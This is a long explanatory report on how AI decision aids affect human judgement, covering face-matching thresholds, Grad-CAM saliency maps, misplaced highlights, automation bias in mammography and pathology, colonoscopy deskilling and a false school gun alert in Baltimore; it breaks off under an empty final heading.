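The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from the French company Idemia for a new national face-matching service. It says that the laboratory's tests show the software "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". Somebody must still choose the setting. Police abandoned a fairer setting on the Cognitec software because it produced too few leads. They will avoid the same dispute with the Idemia software only if it finds nearly as many true matches at a fair threshold as at a lenient one. Its threshold will also need fresh tests on police images, because the old PND threshold does not apply to the new software's scoring scale.

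The replacement algorithm is running late. In late 2025 the Home Office expected to start operational tests in early 2026, and Wilding and Boffey reported that the algorithm would come into use during 2026. By November 2026 the government was planning to make it available to police in 2027. HMICFRS has recommended that the national system and mandatory training be in place by December 2027. In the meantime, police continue to search the PND with the Cognitec software.

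No comprehensive statute governs police use of facial recognition. The government now proposes a specific law and an independent oversight body that could pause deployments, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. The policing minister said in October 2026 that the Police Reform Bill would introduce the framework. Police would have to produce independent test results showing that their technology does not discriminate by age, sex or race. Those results would apply only to the threshold tested, so police would need tests at the threshold they use and new tests whenever they change it. Judged on false positives, the Cognitec software would have passed such a test at a threshold of 0.9 but failed at 0.8.

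## Highlighted regions in medical and industrial images

Software that analyses medical scans or inspects products often highlights part of an image with a box, an arrow or a patch of colour. This saves time when the highlight is in the right place, but a misplaced highlight can cause people to miss a tumour or a crack that they would have found without it.

Two kinds of highlight look similar on a screen. A *mark* shows where the software has detected a possible target, such as a tumour. A *saliency map* shows how much each part of the image influenced the model's output. Suppose a model classifies a chest X-ray as pneumonia because of a label that one hospital prints in the corner of its films. An accurate saliency map would highlight the label, which could help a developer discover that the model had learned to rely on it, whereas a mark on the label would be a mistake. A physician who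 mistook the saliency highlight for a mark would look for disease in the corner of the film.

Software that places marks leaves an image unmarked if nothing scores above its threshold, but software that draws saliency maps usually draws one for every output, including "normal". Almost every image therefore has a bright patch somewhere, even when there is nothing to find.

### How a gradient becomes a coloured overlay

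The most common saliency method is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and found that 57% of them used it. Grad-CAM works on convolutional neural networks, which process an image in layers by passing small filters over it. The software takes five steps:

1. It runs the image through the network and keeps the output of one late layer. This output is a set of small grids, each recording how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image.
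2. It takes the network's score for one class, such as "fracture", and calculates the gradient of that score with respect to every value in the grids. The gradient is how much the score would change if the value rose slightly.
3. It averages the gradients over each grid, which gives one weight per pattern. A positive weight means that the pattern raises the score.
4. At each position, it multiplies each pattern's value by its weight, adds up the results and replaces any negative total with zero.
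5. It stretches the grid to the size of the image, rescales the totals to run from 0 to 1, converts them to colours and lays them over the image.

In symbols, with *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*) for the value of pattern *k* at position (*i*, *j*) and *α*ₖ for its weight, step 4 is:

map(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σₖ *α*ₖ *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*))

Suppose there are only two patterns, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. At a position where their values are 3 and 2, the weighted total is 1.1. Where both values are 1, it is 0.3. Where they are 0 and 4, it is −0.8, which is set to 0. After rescaling, the three positions score 1, 0.27 and 0, and a typical colour scale would show them as red, blue and blank.

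The choice of layer is one of several settings that can make the overlay misleading without producing an error message. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, a widely used network, reduces an image of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 7 by 7. On an X-ray 35 cm wide, each cell is 5 cm wide, so a 1 cm nodule can appear only as a blob several times its real size. An earlier layer has a finer grid but responds more to edges and textures, so its map may outline ribs.

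Stretching the grid also blends neighbouring cells, and many programs smooth the result further. Smoothing removes distracting speckle, but too much can merge two small spots into one that is brightest over the healthy tissue between them.

The cut-off determines how much of the map people see. In the example above, a cut-off of 0.3 would leave the second position blank even though it contributed to the score. Müller describes a study in which one type of map helped experienced chess players choose moves. Two other types made their play worse by highlighting too few or too many positions.

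The colour scale can hide how strong the evidence was. If every total in the example were 100 times smaller, rescaling would produce the same picture, with the same bright red patch. One fixed scale for all images would avoid this, but many maps would then look faint. People may also read red as "diseased" even on a map drawn for the class "healthy", where red marks the areas that support a healthy result.

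In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) note that different highlighting methods can give very different highlights for the same classifier. A highlight can therefore be in the wrong place even when the classifier has made the right decision for the right reason.

### Do the maps depend on what the model learned?

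In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer, and redrew the maps. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains its decisions should change drastically. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM did change. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed, because these methods behaved much like edge detectors and outlined the object regardless of what the network had learned. A map that neatly traces a lung may look convincing to a radiologist, but that is poor evidence that it explains the network's decision.

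*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) later argued that some of the failures may have come from the tasks used in the test rather than from the methods. *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun et al., 2021) tested eight methods on chest X-rays. Every method failed at least one of the tests, which included checking how the maps responded to weight randomisation and how well they located the disease.

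A map that responds to the model's weights, and so passes the randomisation test, can still mislead the person looking at it. In a 2022 user study by Adebayo and colleagues, which Müller includes in her review, participants decided whether to recommend an AI model for sale. Saliency maps helped them to reject a model that relied on a spurious correlation, but not one whose weights had been re-initialised. Participants tended to judge the second model by the labels it gave and ignore the maps.

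### Marks on mammograms

Software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms dates from the 1990s, so radiologists have worked with marks for much longer than with saliency maps. In a 2004 study by Alberdi and colleagues, summarised by Müller and colleagues, some films contained a cancer but had marks only on healthy areas, which led readers to conclude that these patients were free of cancer. The software helped only on cancer-free films that it had correctly left unmarked, perhaps because the lack of marks reassured readers, which would be dangerous if the software had missed a cancer.

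In laboratory experiments reported in *Low prevalence search for cancers in mammograms* (2017), Kunar and colleagues found that correct software marks helped people find cancers. But when the software failed to mark a cancer, people missed it more often than they did without the software.

A later analysis by Alberdi and colleagues (2008) found that marks improved the performance of less able readers and worsened that of more able ones. Averaging over all readers can therefore hide the harm to some of the best ones. Newer software that suggests a category for the whole image can mislead readers by influencing how they interpret what they see, rather than where they look.

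### A red box on the wrong chocolate bar

The clearest measurements of misplaced highlights come from a simulated chocolate factory. In the second of two experiments by Müller and colleagues, 30 people inspected photographs of a mould holding 81 chocolate bars, one of which might have a small fracture. Before each photograph, they saw the AI's classification of the chocolate as faulty or okay. In half the trials, a red box also showed where the AI had supposedly found the fault. Participants had five seconds to decide. The researchers had scripted the AI's outputs, so they could compare matching trials with and without the box.

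| Situation | Errors without box | Errors with box |
|---|---|---|
| Fault present, box on the fault | 33% | 2% |
| Fault present, box on an intact bar | 29% | 54% |
| Fault present, AI missed it (no box) | 43% | 51% |
| No fault, box on an intact bar | 10% | 7% |
| No fault, AI correct (no box) | 3% | 2% |

Only the differences in the first two rows were statistically significant. Eye tracking helped explain the difference in the second row. With a misplaced box, participants searched the rest of the mould for 1.6 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds without a box, and they looked at the real fault in 54% of trials instead of 75%.

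This differs from ordinary automation bias. In the second row, the AI correctly labelled the chocolate as faulty, so anyone who simply believed it would have given the right answer. Many participants seem to have checked the box, found an intact bar and decided that the AI was wrong. Developers promote explanations as a way to check an AI's reasoning, and these participants used the box that way, but they mistakenly treated a bad explanation as proof of a bad decision.

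The boxes still did more good than harm. Each participant saw 70 faults with a correct box and 15 with a misplaced one, so the boxes prevented about 22 errors and caused about four. If people reacted to each box the same way however often the boxes were wrong, boxes would reduce the number of missed faults as long as more than about 45% were correctly placed. In practice, people would probably trust unreliable boxes less, which would reduce both the benefit and the harm.

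Both effects were smaller in the first experiment, where many of the faults were easier to see. Correct boxes reduced errors by 14 percentage points, compared with 31 in the second experiment, and misplaced boxes increased them by 10 points, compared with 25. Highlights may therefore be most dangerous on difficult images, where people most want them. However, the participants weren't trained inspectors, and two-thirds of the moulds contained a fault, a much higher rate than would be expected in a real factory.

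### Arrows in a headset

A wrong highlight can also make people accept something that isn't a target. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, asked 56 psychology students to find one object among 48 similar ones built from toy bricks and spread around a room. The students first studied a picture of the target, then searched while wearing a headset that projects images over the real scene. In some trials, the headset showed an arrow pointing to the object, and in others it showed either a small map of the room with the object highlighted or the target's picture without its location.

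For half the participants, the cue was wrong 17% of the time. In those trials, the target was missing from the room, and the arrow or map indicated a lookalike. The correct response was to report that the target was absent.

These participants were 89% accurate when the arrow was right and 13% accurate when it was wrong. The corresponding figures for the icon were 80% and 43%. (The paper also reports 57% for the icon's wrong trials, but its error estimates fit 43% better.) People without a cue were about 65% accurate, so a wrong arrow lowered accuracy roughly twice as much as a correct one raised it. That comparison is loose, because noticing an object is absent is a different task from finding it. Each participant also saw only two wrong cues of each type.

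The icon's advantage probably came from letting people compare the candidate directly with the target instead of relying on memory. But they took about 15 seconds longer with the icon than with the arrow, and longer than with no cue. On these figures, the arrow gives better overall accuracy if cues are right more than about 77% of the time, and the icon does if they are less reliable. Someone for whom one wrong identification would be a disaster, such as a soldier choosing a target, might reasonably prefer the icon even with a very reliable system.

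### Targets that the software leaves unmarked

A target that the model fails to mark is harder to catch than a false mark, because the user has to search the whole image for it instead of checking one place. Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues measured this difference at Sandia National Laboratories in *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, as part of research on tools for nuclear inspectors. Participants looked for a letter T among very similar shapes, with boxes from a simulated model that was between 50% and 95% accurate.

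Unaided participants judged 79% of images correctly. Participants shown the boxes did better than this even when the model was only half right, and their overall accuracy rose as the model improved. But they also became less likely to notice its remaining errors. In this task and a similar one with photographs of cooling towers, participants often missed more than half of the targets the model had failed to mark.

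In the cooling-tower task, wrong outputs made novices less accurate than they were unaided. A small group of nuclear experts did no worse with wrong outputs than unaided, and still benefited from correct ones. This is encouraging for professional users, but in mammography, marks harmed the more able readers. One possible reason for the difference is that an expert can recognise a cooling tower almost at once, whereas an early cancer may be hard for anyone to see.

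Gastelum and colleagues recommend lowering the threshold so that the model misses fewer targets, even if it produces more false marks. The chocolate experiment gives this some support, because a false box on an intact mould didn't increase errors and shortened decisions by about a second. Such marks are also much easier to dismiss than false sepsis alerts. But too many of them could still cause alarm fatigue, and a false mark is most harmful when the same image contains a real target that the model has missed. A lower threshold makes such misses rarer but puts more false marks on the images where they still occur.

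### When saliency maps help

Saliency maps have a weaker record than marks. Müller's review includes 47 studies that compared people's performance with and without them. In at least some conditions or on some measures, the maps helped in 26 studies, had no effect in 33 and did harm in 14. These counts add up to more than 47 because some studies reported several results, and they don't measure the size of the effects.

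The results differed by task. Some studies asked people about the AI, for example whether it relied on a caption or some other irrelevant feature. Saliency maps often helped with these questions, mainly when the AI was wrong. Other studies asked people about the image itself, such as which bird or disease it showed. The maps rarely helped with those questions, and only when the AI was right.

This pattern occurs because a saliency map shows where the model found its evidence, but not how it used that evidence. The map is useful for discovering that a model is relying on the background. But when an AI confused two similar species of fox, maps didn't help people predict which one it would choose, presumably because both answers depended on the same parts of the animal. Similarly, people asked to estimate someone's age from a photograph already know to look at the wrinkles, but have difficulty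 turning them into a number.

Medical results were mostly disappointing. In a 2019 study by Sayres and colleagues, maps improved physicians' diagnoses only when disease was present, and led them to diagnose disease in normal images. But domain experts took part in fewer than one in ten of the studies Müller reviewed, and only about half of the studies reported statistical tests, so the evidence about professionals is limited. She also had to exclude studies of finding targets in medical images, where maps seem most likely to help, because those studies couldn't separate the map's effect from that of the AI's prediction.

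### Predictions and annotations for nurses

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment that separated the effects of AI predictions and highlighting, using patient records instead of images. In the experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten patient cases and rated their concern from 0 to 10. Every case included vital signs and laboratory results. Participants worked with no AI help, with a predicted percentage chance of an emergency, with AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, or with both the prediction and the annotations.

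*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53–67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96–120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages measure how well participants told emergencies from other cases. Suppose that, without AI, they rated emergencies four points higher than other patients on average. A 60% improvement would widen the gap to 6.4 points. A 100% decline would close it, and a 120% decline would mean rating emergencies 0.8 points lower than other patients.

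Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect. Adding them to the prediction made no significant difference, even when the annotated data didn't support the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which one of the researchers said "swept everything else away".

The algorithm did badly on some cases that nurses found easy without it, so people working with it could in principle have corrected those mistakes. But participants often didn't recognise which predictions were wrong. The figures describe the best and worst predictions among ten cases, so they can't show whether the tool would help or harm on an ordinary ward. Most participants were undergraduates, and the 12 licensed nurses were too few to establish how well experienced staff would resist a misleading prediction. Still, the result is a strong reason to doubt that placing supporting evidence beside a prominent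 score will lead people to question the score.

### Display choices that reduce the cost

Highlights are most useful when a target is hard to find but easy to recognise, such as a fractured chocolate bar. They are less likely to help when people already know where to look or can't judge the highlighted area for themselves. Even in suitable tasks, the designs that help most when the highlights are correct tend to do the most harm when the highlights are wrong.

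Less forceful designs can reduce that damage, but they give up some of the benefit. In a 1993 study by Krupinski and colleagues, a full circle around a suspected tumour on a radiological image helped people detect tumours inside it more than a dashed circle or a pair of vertical bars did, but it made them worse at detecting tumours elsewhere. The headset icon similarly led to fewer wrong identifications but took much longer to use.

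Other changes make saliency maps more informative, but there is no clear evidence that they protect people from wrong maps. In a 2024 study of bone fractures by Famiglini and colleagues, more experienced radiologists did better with finely detailed maps than with coarse ones. Less experienced radiologists did better with ordinary heatmaps than with maps that used red and blue for the presence and absence of a fracture. In six studies that Müller reviewed, people did better when the display combined the map with information about what the AI had recognised in the highlighted area, such as similar images from its data set. But most of these studies tested how well people understood the AI, so a hospital would still need to test whether such a display improves diagnosis.

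Hospitals and factories could also use highlights for training. In two studies, people learning to tell very similar categories apart received saliency maps as feedback, and they were more accurate in a later test. If inspectors could learn where to look this way and then work without highlights, a misplaced highlight could no longer make them stop searching too early.

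## Mammography and colonoscopy: deference to the AI and loss of skill

Working with AI can harm a physician's performance in two ways. She may defer to a wrong suggestion, which can happen on her first day with the software. She may also become less skilled at the task after relying on the AI for a long time, which matters most when she has to work without it. Most of the evidence on deference comes from experiments with mammograms and other diagnostic tasks, while the evidence on loss of skill comes mainly from colonoscopy.

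### Radiologists given the wrong category

Radiologists grade mammograms with BI-RADS, a standard set of categories that helps doctors decide what to do next. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms, each accompanied by a category that the researchers had chosen but presented as an AI system's suggestion. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

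| Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Graded correctly when the AI was right | Graded correctly when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 80% | 20% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81% | 25% |
| 5 very experienced | 11 years | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misgraded more than half of the mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was wrong. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, the inexperienced group typically rated the AI's accuracy at nine out of ten and their own skill at two. Deferring to the AI is reasonable for someone who believes that, and the physicians in the heart-sound experiment deferred in much the same way. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggested grade that was too high,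 which in a clinic would mean unnecessary tests for healthy women.

These figures don't show how much harm such a system would do in practice. Nobody graded the mammograms without AI, so the experiment can't show whether the radiologists would have done better alone. If the mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder to grade, some of the fall in accuracy wasn't caused by the AI.

The AI was also wrong on 30% of the test mammograms, far more often than systems in clinical use. At that rate, the inexperienced radiologists would grade about 62% of mammograms correctly overall. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time and the radiologists reacted to it the same way, they would grade 77% correctly.

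Radiologists in practice might react differently from these participants. People who see frequent mistakes tend to become more sceptical, and a radiologist who has used an excellent system for a year may be less prepared for a wrong suggestion than the participants were. The simulation therefore exaggerates how often radiologists would be misled, but it may understate how strongly each wrong suggestion would influence them.

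In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch suggested showing users how confident the AI is and making them feel accountable for their decisions, but the experiment did not test either remedy.

### False alarms and missed cancers

A more recent study by Taib and colleagues included unaided readings and used a real vendor's software. Ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI while the researchers tracked their eye movements. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that the AI missed a cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14.

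When the AI missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 39%, compared with 71% when they worked alone. They also searched slightly less actively. But when the AI raised a false alarm, they correctly cleared 39% of the cases, compared with 21% without the AI. The low unaided figure suggests that these mammograms looked suspicious to people too. The results fit the advice of Gastelum and colleagues to accept more false marks in exchange for fewer misses.

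Experience may therefore protect people better against false alarms than against misses. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a similar benefit of experience among nine readers of brain scans. On scans where the AI flagged a harmless feature, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable without the AI and only 23% with it. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable either way. Each group contributed only 30 such readings, so the figures are uncertain.

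A radiologist can change her mind after seeing the AI's output without deferring to it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents gave their reasons for revising a category. Some said the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and others said they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. This is more worrying because the AI had made them more confident without showing them anything new.

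### How far pathologists moved towards the AI

Most of these experiments ask whether people accept or reject the AI's answer, but people can also move part of the way towards it. Psychologists call this anchoring when a number that someone has seen has too much influence on their own estimate. A common measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

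Suppose a pathologist thinks that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, the AI's estimate is 60%, and she settles on 50%. She has moved halfway to the AI's estimate, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the AI, and 1 means she adopted its answer.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases they abandoned an acceptable estimate for a worse one after seeing wrong advice. Earlier studies in other medical specialties found rates of 6–11%. The 7% rate is much lower than the failure rates in the mammography experiment, partly because it is a share of all cases, including those where the AI was right or the expert's first estimate was already wrong.

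In a statistical model of the final estimates, similar to the weight of advice, the AI had almost as much influence as the expert's own first estimate. This isn't obviously a mistake, though the paper treats it as evidence of anchoring bias, because averaging two estimates is a good policy when they are about equally accurate and their errors are unrelated. The experts would be giving the AI too much weight only if it were less accurate than they were, or if they gave it the same weight on images where it was plainly wrong.

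Half of the images came with a time limit, and the pathologists relied on the AI more for those images. They didn't abandon good estimates more often under the time limit, but when they did abandon one, they ended up further from the truth. Pathologists who were more experienced, or more confident in their unaided estimates, relied on the AI less.

### Wrong advice from a language model

Language models give advice as fluent text, which can be harder to check than a mark on an image. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a language model whenever they wanted. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in the model's advice on three cases. These physicians reasoned less accurately than those who received unmodified advice.

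All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, so this kind of training doesn't fully prevent people from deferring to an AI's errors. The trial had no untrained group and can't show whether the course helped. It also had no group working unaided, so it can't show whether physicians would do better without a model that sometimes makes such errors.

In another experiment described in the same review, physicians received identical wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under either label. The review suggests that the problem is how clinicians take advice when they are uncertain, rather than anything specific to machines.

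If so, teaching physicians to distrust AI would leave much of the problem unsolved, because they would need to get better at checking advice from any source. Hospitals would still have reason to worry about AI specifically, since bad advice from one model can reach thousands of physicians, while bad advice from a colleague usually reaches only a few.

Physicians can also defer too little. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians diagnosed complex written cases with or without GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial didn't measure which.

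A July 2026 study in *PLOS Digital Health*, led by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas, gives some reason to doubt that physicians learn when to trust an AI by seeing what happens to their patients. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes the study's two experiments, in which an AI labelled patients with a fictional disease as either highly or less sensitive to a treatment. The labels were wrong. In the first experiment, the treatment worked moderately well for both groups, but doctors judged it more effective for the patients labelled highly sensitive. In the second, the treatment had no effect, and the doctors still didn't notice.

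DHInsights calls this "professional laziness", which seems unfair. Viñas attributes it partly to causal illusion, the common tendency to see a causal link where none exists. Acting on the labels could easily strengthen that illusion. Suppose half of all patients recover whatever the doctor does. A doctor who treats 16 of 20 "highly sensitive" patients and four of 20 others will see eight treated patients recover in the first group and two in the second. The labels will look right unless she also counts the untreated patients who recovered. In practice, doctors know far more about their patients and treatments than these doctors knew about a fictional disease, so the illusion may be weaker.

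### Why real screening can still improve

The largest trial of AI in breast screening, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), had more encouraging results. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden to AI-supported reading or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises the results.

| | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
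|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 74% | 81% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group also required 44% fewer readings. The average fell from two readings per woman to about 1.1, so most mammograms had only one human reader. The AI scored each mammogram for risk, and those with the highest scores still went to two radiologists.

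Interval cancers are cancers found between screening rounds, after a mammogram that seemed clear. If a radiologist misses a cancer by trusting the AI, it could later appear as an interval cancer. The AI group had slightly fewer of them, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial shows that AI support wasn't much worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

The laboratory results are compatible with this success because researchers deliberately select many cases in which the AI is wrong. As a rough calculation, suppose radiologists without AI find 74 of every 100 cancers, as in MASAI. With AI, suppose they find 90% of the cancers it marks but only 39% of those it misses, as in Taib's experiment. If the AI marks 90 of the 100 cancers, the radiologists find 81 of those and four of the other ten, for a total of 85. They miss three or four cancers that they would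 have found alone, and find about 14 that they would have missed. If the AI marks only 70 cancers, they find 75, about one more than they would without AI.

The benefit also depends on the AI finding cancers that people overlook. DenseBreast-info cites studies in which AI identified 27–58% of interval cancers on earlier mammograms that radiologists had judged negative. Radiologists might have dismissed some of the AI's marks, so they might have caught fewer of these cancers than the AI identified.

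In MASAI, AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but reduced interval cancers by only 0.2 per 1,000. This suggests that most of the additional cancers wouldn't have come to light before the next screening round. Finding them sooner may save lives, but some may have grown so slowly that they never needed treatment, which is called overdiagnosis. The trial didn't measure deaths or overdiagnosis. It also used only one AI system in one country's screening programme, and it didn't test whether radiologists became worse at reading mammograms without AI.

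### Colonoscopies before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. AI systems mark suspected growths on the live video. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which these systems raised the detection rate from 37% to 45%. In an evaluation at Zhou's institution, however, AI made no significant difference to the rate.

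*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) examined how endoscopists who are used to AI perform without it. Four Polish centres had introduced AI in late 2021 for a trial in which it was switched on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

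| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| After introduction | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | On | 734 | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before.

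But this was an observational study, and the patients may have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. If the additional patients were less likely to have adenomas, the detection rate would have fallen even if the endoscopists were just as skilled as before. The adjustment can't rule this out, particularly as the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients. Zhou adds that the study didn't record how long endoscopists spent examining the bowel, which can greatly affect what they find.

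The detection rate with AI on was also lower than expected. An earlier trial of the same product found that it increased detection by about 20%. If the patients and the endoscopists' skill had stayed the same, we would expect AI-assisted colonoscopies to find adenomas in about 34% of patients, but they found them in only 25%. A change in the patients would explain why both rates were low in the second period. Loss of skill could also explain it, if endoscopists searched less thoroughly even with the AI on.

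Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the endoscopists in the comparison groups had become worse at working without it. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether those endoscopists had used AI before each trial.

The decline was also uneven. The detection rate of the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while that of the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The five women therefore account for about two-thirds of the drop in detections. There is no obvious reason why AI would affect women more, but unusually high rates tend to fall when measured again because some of them were partly due to luck. Rates also fell most at the centres where they were highest initially, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean.

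The adenomas that endoscopists stopped finding may have been mostly the less dangerous ones. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy was almost identical in the two periods. But these are rare, and the study was too small to rule out a substantial fall.

### Lost skill or lost attention?

Even if AI did cause the decline, "deskilling" may be the wrong name for it. Endoscopists with decades of practice would probably not forget how to recognise an adenoma within three months. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced people were unlikely to change much in so short a time. They say this to dismiss other changes over time as an explanation, but it also counts against a loss of skill caused by AI.

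A loss of attention is more plausible. The researchers suggest that endoscopists who get used to AI may become less motivated and less focused without it. Fortune (2025) reports that Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suspected overreliance. An endoscopist who is used to seeing a marker around each growth may search less carefully even when she knows the AI is off. She could presumably recover from this faster than from a loss of ability.

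The study cites an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which people moved their eyes less while watching colonoscopy videos with AI. This supports the idea that AI changes how people search, but the experiment measured them while the AI was on, so it is better evidence of reliance during use than of a lasting effect.

In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) also distinguish automation bias from what they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and put their effort elsewhere, for example into exposing more of the bowel wall to the camera. They argue that this is unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills staff need when the AI is absent or wrong, and they recommend regular periods of work with the AI turned off. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their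 work as "hypothesis-generating" and call for trials to determine whether the effect is real.

### Later studies of colonoscopy

The best evidence since then comes from Norway. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The researchers measured how often the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

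| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100–1,000 previous colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they were using it, but made no significant difference to the experienced ones. Neither group performed significantly better or worse afterwards than before. For experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This interval includes a modest decline but excludes one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69.

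The studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish endoscopists alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may fade once endoscopists stop using AI, which would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of skill. Their measure would also miss a decline limited to polyps smaller than 5 mm.

Ordinary learning could have hidden some deskilling in the inexperienced group, since an average of about 17 months passed between their first and last phases. The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI didn't decline after AI was introduced. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called that result reassuring, but Pedersen and colleagues caution that three years is long enough for endoscopists to improve for other reasons.

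People who learn with AI from the start may never develop the skill that experienced endoscopists could lose. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found instead that endoscopists trained with AI had better quality measures in their later colonoscopies than those trained without it. But the comparison included only six endoscopists, so a difference in talent between two or three of them could have produced the result.

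## School gun detection: a cancelled alert that still brought armed police

On 20 October 2025, three officials in Baltimore County, Maryland, reviewed an AI gun alert from Kenwood High School, saw no gun and cancelled the alert within two minutes. They judged the image correctly, whereas AI sometimes misled the radiologists and endoscopists in the studies above. The first police officer still arrived 17 minutes after the cancellation, and officers with guns drawn detained four students who were waiting for a lift home after football practice. One of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, had been eating a bag of Doritos.

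### From camera frame to alert

The alert came from Omnilert Gun Detect, which the county's school district introduced in 2023 under a $2.66 million contract that runs to May 2027, according to Conduit Street's *Safer Schools* (2023). The software uses the schools' existing security cameras. It searches the frames for people and nearby objects, as The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips* explained, and flags any object that looks enough like a gun.

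Two groups of people then check the image, starting with Omnilert's monitoring team. If the team thinks the image may show a gun, it forwards the picture, a short video and the camera's location to the district, where trained safety staff validate or cancel the alert. Under the procedure in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the safety department notifies the police if the alert is validated, and nobody takes further action if it is cancelled.

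The system notifies principals, other administrators and police officers before the district's reviewers have decided on an alert, then sends them a second message if the reviewers cancel it. Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the county police. The district says these notifications are only for awareness. Sending them early is useful because a principal who learns of a real gunman two minutes sooner can start locking doors. But it also sends a picture of a supposed gunman to the phones of people who have no part in judging it, and if the alert is cancelled, the district relies on them to read the correction.

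### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood

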